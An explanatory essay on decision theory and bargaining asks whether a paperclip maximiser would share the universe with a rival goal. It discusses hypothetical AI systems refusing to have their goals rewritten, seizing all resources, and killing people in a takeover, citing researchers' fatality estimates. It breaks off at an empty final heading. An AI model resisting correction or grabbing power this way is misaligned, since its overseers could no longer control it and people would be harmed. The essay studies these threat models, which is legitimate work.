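# Would a maximiser split the universe evenly with a rival goal?

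## The maximiser, its rival and what an even split means

Suppose that one agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, and another wants as many staples as possible. They share a fixed stock of matter, so any matter used for staples cannot be used for paperclips. How they would divide the stock, and how they ought to, is a question for both ethics and decision theory, the study of how choices should follow from an agent's beliefs and desires. The staples stand for any rival goal, meaning another agent's goal that competes for the same resources and that the first agent does not value for its own sake. If the rival goal is human flourishing, the problem looks more serious but has the same structure.

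An even split is appealing because neither goal seems privileged. To an observer with no stake in either product, a universe of paperclips looks no better than a universe of staples, so there seems to be no reason to give one of them the larger share.

### An agent that wants only paperclips

*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, traces the paperclip example to a mailing-list post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

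The usual definition comes from *Paperclip maximizer*, a page on the online reference site Arbital. An expected paperclip maximiser takes the action that it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips. More precisely, its utility (its score for how good an outcome is) is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. So ten paperclips that last a year each count for as much as one that lasts ten years, and the trillionth paperclip counts for as much as the first. Staples and everything else matter only as a means to paperclips.

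A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action it expects to yield the largest total of one thing. It can make mistakes. Arbital allows for a "bounded" maximiser, which has limited powers of calculation but always prefers, of two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. The same definition describes the rival, with staples in place of paperclips.

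According to LessWrong, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser and because the goal seems to carry little danger or emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. A bland goal helps when the question is about shares, because if one of the agents wanted to cure cancer, most readers would start by asking whether it deserved more than half. Arbital also describes a paperclip as something humans would find worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective, so the human side gains nothing from the other side's share. Many readers took the story as a warning about giving an AI a foolish instruction, but Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a machine that ends up with a goal its makers never gave it. How the agent got its goal makes no difference to the division of the universe.

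There is also little reason to expect the agent to outgrow its paperclip goal. Bostrom argues that an agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time, and that turning itself into something that wants staples would generally mean fewer paperclips. If such a change led to more paperclips, the same reasoning would favour it. The agent would therefore make a concession to staples only if doing so led to more paperclips.

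### Utility, and why its scale is arbitrary

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. When an agent is unsure what an action will bring about, it can weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The total is the action's expected utility, and under expected utility theory the agent should choose the action with the highest total.

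The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking.

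We can use lotteries to measure the gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who would most like to holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok is therefore at 3/4 if Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or at 4 if they are at 1 and 5, and both scales describe the same preferences. We can measure the paperclip agent's preferences in the same way, by offering it a choice between half the matter for sure and a lottery that gives it either all the matter or none, then finding the chance of getting all of it at which the agent is indifferent.

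John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this method works for any agent whose preferences meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out. The agent can compare any two options. Its comparisons do not run in circles. For any option that lies between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good. Replacing one prize in a lottery with a prize the agent likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Its preferences fix its utility function, except that we can multiply every utility by a positive constant and add the same constant to each. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in this way, using different zeros and units to describe the same temperatures. So a utility of zero has no special meaning, and one agent's units of utility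 can't be converted into another's.

### Linear, concave and convex

Whether the agent accepts an offer of half depends on how its utility rises with its share of the resources. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* defines the utility of a quantity of resources as how good an outcome the agent could achieve with it. The function is linear if each extra unit is worth as much as the one before, concave if each is worth less, and convex if each is worth more. The table gives one example of each, where x is the agent's share and utility runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The gamble is a 50% chance of everything and a 50% chance of nothing.

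| Utility of share x | Half for sure | The gamble | Choice | Sure share worth the same as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 0.50 | 0.50 | Indifferent | 50% |
| Concave: √x | 0.71 | 0.50 | Takes the half | 25% |
| Convex: x² | 0.25 | 0.50 | Gambles | 71% |

Concave utility is familiar in humans. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that money is worth less to people the more of it they have. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a lottery ticket offers a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats, and it makes sense for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for it but not for a pauper. *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* gives a simpler example in which the first dollar buys the bread that prevents starvation and the second buys a circus ticket, so one sure dollar is better than a 60% chance of two. The same discussion argues by analogy that humanity is risk-averse about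 how much of the universe it gets. States may also be risk-averse. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* supposes that the United States and China each have a 50% chance of an overwhelming advantage and are risk-averse about their share of future resources, and concludes that some guaranteed division would be better for both than the gamble.

Convex utility is less familiar but easy to construct. For example, an agent might value pairs of paperclips, counting each possible pair once. Doubling the number of paperclips roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so half the universe would give this agent only about a quarter of the utility of the whole.

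The paperclip maximiser's utility is linear in paperclips, but it belongs in the linear row only if its utility is also linear in matter, which requires each further tonne of matter to make as many paperclips as the last. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes that assumption explicitly and calculates that a linear paperclip agent with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would need an offer of more than half the universe to keep it from trying. A concave agent would settle for less, sometimes far less. In one of the paper's examples, an agent whose utility function flattens out quickly prefers a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of unlimited wealth.

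None of the curves makes half the right amount. The 50% in the linear row comes from the odds of the gamble, and with a 70% chance of winning, the same agent would want a guaranteed 70%. All three agents prefer the whole to any part of it, so the table gives no reason for an agent that can take everything (what economists call a corner solution) to stop at half.

### What "should be expected" could mean

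To ask whether a maximiser should be expected to split the universe evenly is to ask one of three things:

- *Prediction*: would an informed observer forecast an even split?
- *Rationality*: would the agent be making a mistake, by its own lights or by some standard of reason, if it refused one?
- *Morality*: would the agent be doing wrong if it refused?

People's choices often differ from what would be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both preferences, because both choices involve the same trade-off between an extra 1% chance of a prize and an extra $100. Anyone who used expected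 utility theory to predict these people's choices would get at least one wrong, but that wouldn't settle whether the people or the theory was mistaken.

For a paperclip maximiser, predicting what the agent will do is nearly the same as working out what expected utility theory requires of it. By definition, the agent acts on its expectations about paperclips, so the action it expects to yield the most is both the one to forecast and the one the theory requires.

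The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, calls that requirement a minimal account of rationality. An agent's attitudes must fit together, but the account doesn't address which desires are appropriate. An agent can want nothing but paperclips without breaking its rules. Philosophers who think that reason also constrains goals need a further argument, which expected utility theory alone can't provide.

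Morality can diverge from both prediction and rationality. An agent might give up half the stock only because it fears a fight, in which case the split is predictable and rational but not morally motivated. Morality might also require a split that no one would predict and that the agent could refuse without inconsistency.

### What "evenly" could mean

An even split usually means that each goal gets half of the matter, but this may not produce equal numbers of each product. If a staple takes a third of the metal that a paperclip does, equal matter produces three times as many staples as paperclips. The goals could also split the time, with each getting all of the matter for half of it. Because the maximiser counts paperclip-seconds, it would value this as highly as having half of the matter for all of the time, provided that converting the matter used no time or resources.

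But "evenly" could instead mean equal chances, with a fair coin toss deciding who gets everything. A linear agent values this exactly as much as half the matter, though other agents don't. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) describes a paperclip AI that scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and a staple AI with the same threshold for staples. If each converts half, both score 0, which is no better than a war that devastates them both. A fair coin would give each a 50% chance of complete success.

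A third possibility is equal satisfaction, a division that leaves both agents equally well off by their own standards. If the paperclip agent has the concave utility from the table (√x) and the staple agent has linear utility, an even split of the matter gives them utilities of 0.71 and 0.50. A coin toss for all the matter leaves one agent at 1 and the other at 0. Both reach 0.62 when about 38% of the matter goes to paperclips and 62% to staples.

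This answer depends on the scales used for the two utility functions. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so the staple agent's utilities can be doubled without changing its preferences, but the split at which the two agents' utilities are equal then gives paperclips about 61%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with two holidaymakers, who can rank three cities identically and accept the same lotteries even if Cardiff is a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other. To say that a paperclip agent and a staple agent are equally satisfied, someone must first choose a normalisation, a rule for putting the two utility functions on a common scale, and the agents' preferences do not determine which rule to choose.

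## What a maximiser does when no one can stop it

Suppose the paperclip agent controls all matter, and nobody can take any of it back, punish the agent or offer it anything in return. Let p be the share of matter it turns into paperclips and s the share it turns into staples, so that p + s = 1. The agent's utility is p, because it values only paperclips and each tonne of matter makes as many of them as the last. It therefore chooses p = 1, the largest value available, and makes no staples.

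An even split would give the agent a utility of 0.5, half of what it could get by keeping everything. The agent also refuses to give away a smaller share, because that would still lower its utility. Using 1% of the matter for staples would reduce the number of paperclips that could ever exist by 1%, and the agent would get nothing in return.

The same goes for agents with concave or convex utility, since √p and p² are also highest when p = 1. Even an agent that values each extra paperclip much less than the one before takes the last tonne of matter. It would leave matter alone only if collecting it would use up more paperclips than it would yield.

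Yudkowsky gives an example on a larger scale in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 0.000000045% of the sky. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a hole for Earth would lose that fraction of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. Even if he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more things than that to choose from. In the same way, the universe is so large that a gift to the rival would take only a tiny share of the maximiser's resources, but the maximiser still has no reason to make it.

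### Why the agent would refuse a mixed goal

Someone who couldn't persuade the agent to share might try to rewrite its goal so that it would divide the matter evenly. The agent would judge the new goal by the old one, as Bostrom and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) both argue. Keeping the old goal gives p = 1 and accepting the new one gives p = 0.5, so the agent refuses. It would be content with half after the change, but that doesn't matter to it now because it values only paperclips.

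Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), concluding that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of self-modification and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds the condition that the goal itself must not endorse the change. It also lists learning systems that break these conditions. Model-free agents learn which actions bring reward without evaluating future scenarios, so they never apply their current utility function to the results of a change. Q-learning, a common training method, doesn't account for how a self-modification would affect the agent's later behaviour.

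The paperclip maximiser in the thought experiment meets all of these conditions, but a real machine might not, and its goal could then drift. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) reports that an agent that only lacks knowledge keeps its goal, but that if an agent optimises imperfectly, its alignment with the original goal can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself. This is a reason to doubt that a fallible paperclip agent would want only paperclips forever, but not a reason to expect it to drift towards staples in particular, or to stop at half if it did.

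*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) objects that instrumental rationality, the requirement to take the means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Keeping a goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it. But once the agent has abandoned the goal, it no longer has that end, so it isn't failing to take the means to any end it has. On this view, the agent isn't acting irrationally at any moment when it abandons a goal.

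One reply is that the agent decides whether to give up its goal while it still has that goal, and refusing is the better way to achieve it. Whichever side is right about rationality in general, the maximiser will refuse, because abandoning the goal of making paperclips very rarely leads to more paperclips. The exceptions mostly involve other agents who would reward the change, and there are no such agents here.

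### Giving the rival some weight

So far the agent has cared about nothing but paperclips, which may make the result look like a product of its fanaticism. Suppose instead that it values staples for their own sake, and almost as much as paperclips. It ranks outcomes by a weighted sum, a combined utility function that multiplies each goal by a fixed weight and adds the results:

U = 0.51p + 0.49s

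Since s = 1 − p, this equals U = 0.49 + 0.02p, which still rises with p, so the agent makes only paperclips. Its utility is 0.51 if everything becomes paperclips, 0.50 with an even split and 0.49 if everything becomes staples. An even split would give it only about 2% less utility than the best result, but a maximiser takes the best option however small the difference.

If the weights are exactly equal, U is 0.5 whatever the agent does, so an even split is as good as any other, including all paperclips or all staples. A small difference between the goals can break this tie. If the weights apply to individual paperclips and staples, and a staple takes slightly less metal than a paperclip, a tonne of metal is worth more as staples, so the agent makes only staples.

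With a weighted sum, the agent asks of each tonne which use is worth more, and when every tonne is alike it gets the same answer every time. The weights determine which goal gets the matter, but they aren't shares of it. (What the weights should be depends on how someone puts the two goals on a common scale, a problem that comes up again with merged goals.)

A paperclip maximiser would not always have reason to refuse a mixed goal. Suppose someone offered to rewrite it to give paperclips a weight of 0.51 and staples a weight of 0.49. If the two products took the same amount of metal, the rewritten agent would still turn everything into paperclips, so the original would lose nothing by accepting. But if a tonne of metal made more than about 4% more staples than paperclips, the rewritten agent would switch entirely to staples. The original would therefore have reason to refuse unless it could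 rule that out.

### What does produce a mixture

An agent divides the matter when each goal matters less to it the more that goal already has. One way to represent this is with logarithms:

U = w ln p + (1 − w) ln s

Here w is the weight on paperclips. Doubling a goal's share always adds the same amount to utility, so a given quantity of matter adds more when that share is small. At the best split, a little more matter must add the same utility in either use, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving some across. The added utility per unit of matter is w/p for paperclips and (1 − w)/s for staples. These are equal when p = w and s = 1 − w, so each goal's share of the matter equals its weight. An agent with a weight of 0.49 on staples gives them 49%. It always gives staples something, because the logarithm falls without limit as the share approaches zero.

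Square roots also produce a mixture, but the goal with the lower weight gets a smaller share. If the agent maximises w√p + (1 − w)√s, the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. With weights of 0.99 for paperclips and 0.01 for staples, staples get (0.01/0.99)² times as much as paperclips, or about 0.01% of the whole.

An agent could also value only the smaller of the two amounts, for example if each finished item needs one paperclip and one staple. Any excess of one over the other is wasted, so the agent makes the amounts equal. The table shows how much goes to staples under each rule.

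| What the agent maximises | Staples' weight 0.50 | Staples' weight 0.49 | Staples' weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Any share | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted logarithms | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Weighted square roots | 50% | 48% | 0.01% |
| Weighted squares | 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The smaller amount (no weights) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the agent's utility squares each goal's share of the universe and weights the two goals equally, an even split is its worst choice. Splitting evenly yields a utility of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for giving everything to either goal.

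For an agent that faces no outside pressure, an even split is the single best choice only if it values paperclips and staples equally, with diminishing returns on both, or values them only in combination. Either way, it values staples for their own sake, so it isn't a paperclip maximiser.

### An agent that is unsure which goal is right

An agent might want to do whatever is right without knowing what that is. Suppose it is 60% confident that it ought to make paperclips and 40% confident that it ought to make staples. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and MacAskill (2025) says in *Better Futures* that people should take it into account in their decisions. For example, under moral uncertainty he would tentatively give bads such as suffering about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness.

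The most direct method is to maximise expected value, using the agent's confidence in each moral view in the way that the umbrella example used the chance of rain. If each view values its own product linearly and both have the same amount at stake, the agent maximises

0.6p + 0.4s

This is another weighted sum, so everything becomes paperclips, even though the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that this is a complete mistake. Only further information could otherwise change its mind. If it could find out which goal was right without losing much value, it would do better to wait, because acting on the truth would give it a value of 1, while acting now gives it an expected value of 0.6. Once it knew, it would still put everything into one goal.

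Many people find it reckless to bet the universe on a 60% chance. Another objection is that a very unlikely view can determine what the agent does if the stakes are high enough on that view. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in the paperclip view and 1% confident in the staple view, but a universe of staples is worth 1,000 times as much on the staple view as a universe of paperclips is on the paperclip view. Staples then score 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and paperclips score 0.99, so the agent makes only staples. The comparison also requires a unit of value common to both views, which neither view provides.

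Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested that an agent unsure which moral view is right imagine a parliament. Each view sends delegates in proportion to the agent's confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Under simple majority rule, 60 paperclip delegates out of 100 could take everything. In Bostrom and Ord's version, the delegates therefore bargain as if each motion's chance of passing were proportional to its votes. If talks fail, the 40 staple delegates have a 40% chance of getting everything, and a 60–40 division gives each side something worth as much as its chance. If the delegates are at all risk-averse, they prefer the division. But nobody can observe this parliament, and its decisions depend on who sets the agenda, how the delegates bargain and how they feel about risk. Two people with the same moral beliefs could therefore set up the model differently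 and get different answers.

A more precise version treats the moral views as parties to a bargain. The agent works out what each view would gain compared with having no deal, raises each gain to the power of its confidence in that view, and chooses the option with the largest product. If both sides get nothing without a deal, it maximises

p^0.6 × s^0.4

This leads to the same choice as the weighted logarithms, so 60% of the matter goes to paperclips and 40% to staples. Doubling all of one view's utilities doesn't change the split, so the views don't need a common unit. But the result depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each side expects to get without a deal. If paperclips would get half the matter anyway and staples nothing, they bargain only over the other half, and the final split is 80–20. Someone has to invent the disagreement point for two moral views inside one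 agent's head, because they don't face real consequences for failing to agree, as separate agents would.

Under a property-rights approach, the agent divides resources among views in proportion to its confidence in each. If it has 60% confidence in the paperclip view and 40% in the staple view, it uses 60% of the matter according to the first and 40% according to the second, and it can make trades between the two shares that are better on both views. This is simple, and it stops an unlikely view from determining everything the agent does just because the stakes are enormous according to that view. But it also gives a view no extra resources when much more really is at stake. The approach also works badly for moral views that are about prohibitions. If turning anything into paperclips is a terrible wrong according to one view, using 40% of the matter in line with that view still lets the agent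 make paperclips from the rest.

Each of these dividing methods gives an even split only if the agent is equally confident in the two goals. An agent that maximises expected value is then indifferent among all the splits, as it was with equal weights. None of this applies to the paperclip maximiser, which isn't trying to find out what is right. It might take other agents' uncertainty about ethics into account, but it would still rank its own options by paperclips.

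### Would an agent that cared a little spare a sliver?

Real agents may have messier preferences than a maximiser. If the rival goal is human flourishing, even a tiny share of the universe could keep everyone alive, so a little concern for people might matter a great deal. AI researchers disagree about whether it would.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that an AI is fairly likely to care slightly about what humans want. Humans care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to this. AI systems learn by imitating humans, and their training rewards them for being kind or appearing to be. Their preferences may also have many separate parts, any of which could include some kindness, and there is little pressure to remove kindness that uses almost no resources. Christiano finds it hard to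 see how anyone could be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that if AIs had all the power and no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, and that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. They might lose closer to a trillionth if they kept people only as digital copies. Greenblatt guesses an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because others would offer them something in return. He gives about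 a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or racing each other. Together these estimates give about a 70% chance that AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

He still expects about half of all people to die in a takeover, with roughly a 25% chance of extinction, partly because the AIs might kill people while seizing power. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

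In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the disagreement depends partly on what "caring a little" means. One reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't imply giving it a slight share of the resources. If he values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, he buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of his fruit budget on apples. If preserving Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI would lose a tiny fraction of its resources, but that fraction would contain about a hundred billion stars. An AI that valued Earth as highly as a million stars put to its favourite use would care about Earth quite a lot by most standards, and would still choose the galaxy.

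Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which the agent is willing to spend some small fraction of its resources even after learning how much it has. That is closer to the logarithmic agent, which divides its resources among its goals in proportion to their weights. The reader thought this described some human behaviour well but fitted generic agents trained by reinforcement learning poorly. Greenblatt thinks it is fairly natural, though he grants that an agent that cares purely about the final arrangement of matter would end up not caring about keeping humans alive. A paperclip maximiser is such an agent, so he and the reader agree about the case in the thought experiment.

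However, an agent could leave humans a sliver even if its values don't have diminishing returns. In another comment on the notes, a reader imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each human it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to humans and gains 1,000 for each star it keeps. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid doing so. It wouldn't give humans more stars than they needed to stay alive, because each extra star would be worth 1,000 units if kept and only 10 if given away. The reader thought there was only about a 1% chance that training would produce an AI like this.

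Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that almost any slight concern an AI had for humans would go wrong. In the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that having some human-like values isn't the same as having all human values at a low weight. An AI might have something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature, but no wish for people to flourish. Its preferences would also affect one another. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to alter people.

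Soares and Yudkowsky then suppose that an AI does spend a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until someone wishes for humanity's destruction, fix the values of the 2020s in place forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, to show that few of the ways an AI could care slightly about people would be good for humans.

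In his reply to Greenblatt, Soares repeated that any weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that today's people probably wouldn't be what the AI liked best. He also noted that they agreed on the larger point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave humanity as something like zoo animals. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a further reason for an AI not to spare people, unrelated to their share of the resources: a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, and killing everyone may be easier than guarding against that.

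The human example is some evidence for Christiano's side that selection can produce concern for the weak, but it is a single example, and the examples from Soares and Yudkowsky show that the amount of concern isn't all that matters. Greenblatt's probabilities are guesses about minds that nobody has built yet. The dispute is therefore hard to settle, but it doesn't affect the question of an even split, because the amounts at issue are around a billionth of the resources or less. Half the universe is 500 million times a billionth. Even Greenblatt's threshold for a large motive is only one part in a thousand. To give up half, an AI would have to care about humans about as much as about everything else combined, with diminishing returns on both.

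### Goals with a cap

Giving the agent a goal it can finish might be a more promising way to leave room for staples. Suppose its goal is to have exactly one million paperclips, so its utility is 1 if there are exactly a million and 0 otherwise. A million ordinary paperclips weigh about a tonne, which leaves practically the whole universe for staples.

Bostrom considered this case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and argued that the agent might still want everything. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its memories of making the paperclips might be false. Its expected utility is the probability that exactly a million exist. If it can always raise that probability slightly by building more sensors and computers to check, it has a use for every remaining tonne. The result is then a corner solution again, with all the remaining matter going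 to checking equipment instead of paperclips and none to staples.

Humans don't usually behave like this because endless checking would get in the way of other things they want. Even a slight interest in staples would stop the capped agent from checking endlessly too. Suppose that once it has used 1% of the matter for checking, its remaining chance of error is one in a trillion. Using the other 99% for more checking can raise its expected utility by at most a trillionth. If it also gains a billionth of a unit of utility for turning all the matter into staples, and proportionally less for part of it, turning that 99% into staples is worth almost 1,000 times as much. So this agent gives staples at least 99% of the universe even though it cares a billion times more about its paperclip target, whereas the earlier agent, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, gave them none.

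A deadline can also remove an agent's reason to keep taking resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow suggests that an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because hoarding would delay the milk. But after delivering it, the agent might still convert the planet into computers to make sure that it really had. If the goal is instead to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, nothing the agent does after that can change whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to take the rest of the universe or to protect it for anyone else.

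A repeating target, such as ten million paperclips every year, gives the agent some reason for restraint. Tearing up the Earth to double-check this year's count could cause a disaster that stops next year's production, and after thousands of recounts, such a disaster is more likely than a counting error. But if the target has no final year, the agent also has a reason to stockpile matter and energy for the distant future.

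Yudkowsky doubts that modest goals would stay modest. Even an agent that only looks for a good enough result could build a maximiser to do the job, because that could also be good enough and its goal doesn't rule it out. He also thinks that an AI produced by training would probably have many preferences, perhaps a hundred, and that one of them would probably be open-ended, so that the AI could always do slightly better by using more energy. If the other ninety-nine had caps, the AI could satisfy them with a small part of the universe and would then use the rest for the open-ended one.

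## What rivals agree to when they could fight

The paperclip agent keeps all the matter when nobody can stop it. But if the staple agent can fight for the matter and might win, the paperclip agent may get more paperclips by giving up some of it than by risking all of it, even though it still sees no value in staples.

### The deals that beat a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that war is costly whoever wins. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war produced. They can't know how the war would end, but they may know the odds, and that is enough to find a deal.

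Suppose the stock is 100 units of matter and agent A would beat agent B with probability 0.6. War destroys 10 units, and the winner takes the rest. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 to A and 0.4 × 90 = 36 to B. A prefers any share above 54 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 36, so both prefer peace if A's share is between 54 and 64.

In Fearon's general formula, this bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are each side's losses from war, all measured as shares of the stock. In the example, A's loss is 6 and B's is 4, because A expected to win 60% of the matter that the war destroys. In Fearon's own example, two players can either divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 is better for both.

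Fearon shows that such a range always exists if there is some true probability that A would win, the stock is finely divisible, and neither side prefers a gamble to a sure share equal to what the gamble would yield on average.

His cost terms measure costs relative to the value of winning, so a side with little to gain from victory has high costs even if it would suffer little damage. A maximiser has a great deal to gain, because it has a use for everything it could win, and it minds deaths and ruins only if they mean fewer paperclips. Unless fighting used up a lot of matter or time, two maximisers would therefore have low costs and only a narrow range of deals to choose from.

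### Picking one deal from the range

A wants 64 and B wants to give it only 54. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose between them, now called the Nash bargaining solution. It is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which here is the value of fighting. If A gets x, its gain is x − 54 and B's gain is (100 − x) − 36, so the product is

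(x − 54)(64 − x)

If A and B are dividing 100 units, and fighting would leave A with 54 and B with 36, the Nash bargaining solution picks the split with the highest product of their gains over fighting. This product is 9 when A gets 55, 25 when A gets 59 and 16 when A gets 62. It is highest at 59, so A gets 59 and B gets 41, and each is 5 units better off than if it had fought.

As in the bargain between moral views, the two sides don't need a common unit of utility. The solution also treats the two sides alike if their positions are alike, and that condition needs a separate defence.

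With even odds and equal losses from war, fighting is worth 45 to each agent and the Nash solution is 50–50. If war would instead take 5 units from A and 25 from B, fighting would be worth 45 to A and 25 to B, and A would get 60. Linear agents split evenly only when their strength and losses are equal, or when an advantage in one happens to cancel a disadvantage in the other. The calculation doesn't depend on what the agents want the matter for, so a staple agent gets half if it is as dangerous as its rival, and a weaker agent would get less even if its goal were far nobler.

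Agents can also change how dangerous they are. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two sides that can turn some of their resources into weapons before they fight or negotiate. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. If the two sides are alike and expect war, each turns a quarter of the combined stock into weapons, which leaves the odds even but uses up half the stock before the war begins.

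Expecting a settlement may not reduce arming much, because under the Nash solution more weapons mean a better disagreement point and so a better deal. Suppose the two agents in the example can arm in this way and settle at the Nash solution, and that war would destroy a tenth of whatever was left. Each then puts about 24 of the 100 units into weapons, and they split the remaining 53 or so evenly. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that rules less sensitive to threats lead to less arming. Of the three rules they compare, "equal sacrifice" is the best when the two sides have little to gain from trade. Under this rule, each side falls equally far short of the best deal it could have hoped for.

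### Taking turns to make offers

Nash's solution identifies a deal but doesn't describe how the two sides would reach it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) supplies a procedure. One agent proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, it makes the next proposal one round later, and they alternate until one accepts. Delay makes a share less valuable: a share received one round later is worth only d times as much as the same share now, where d is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor.

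Suppose both agents have the same discount factor, and let x be the share that whoever is proposing can expect to get. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth dx now. The proposer therefore has to offer dx and can keep the rest:

x = 1 − dx, so x = 1/(1 + d)

The first proposer gets 67% if d is 0.5, 53% if d is 0.9 and just over 50% if d is 0.99. As the loss from delay shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and each side's share approaches half.

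Ray (2006) proves in *Binding Agreements I* that this is the only possible outcome if neither agent relies on threats it wouldn't carry out. Without that condition, any division could hold. For example, both agents could always propose 80–20 and refuse anything less than their own share. But an agent that expects 80 in the next round should accept slightly less than 80 now, so it wouldn't carry out its threat to refuse.

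If the agents differ in patience, the first proposer gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is its own discount factor and d₂ is the other agent's. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it gets 67%. Shorter rounds don't help the less patient agent, since 0.999 and 0.998 also give 67%. The agent that loses value twice as fast from waiting gets about half as much. Rubinstein also considers agents that lose a fixed amount each round instead of discounting. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other agent, it gets everything, however small the difference.

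A paperclip maximiser can be very patient in negotiations because it doesn't discount later paperclip-seconds, so a year of talks loses it only one year out of the lifetime of the universe. It would get about half the universe when bargaining with an equally patient staple maximiser, but could hold out for nearly everything if its rival discounted the future by 1% a year.

### Where the threat of war comes in

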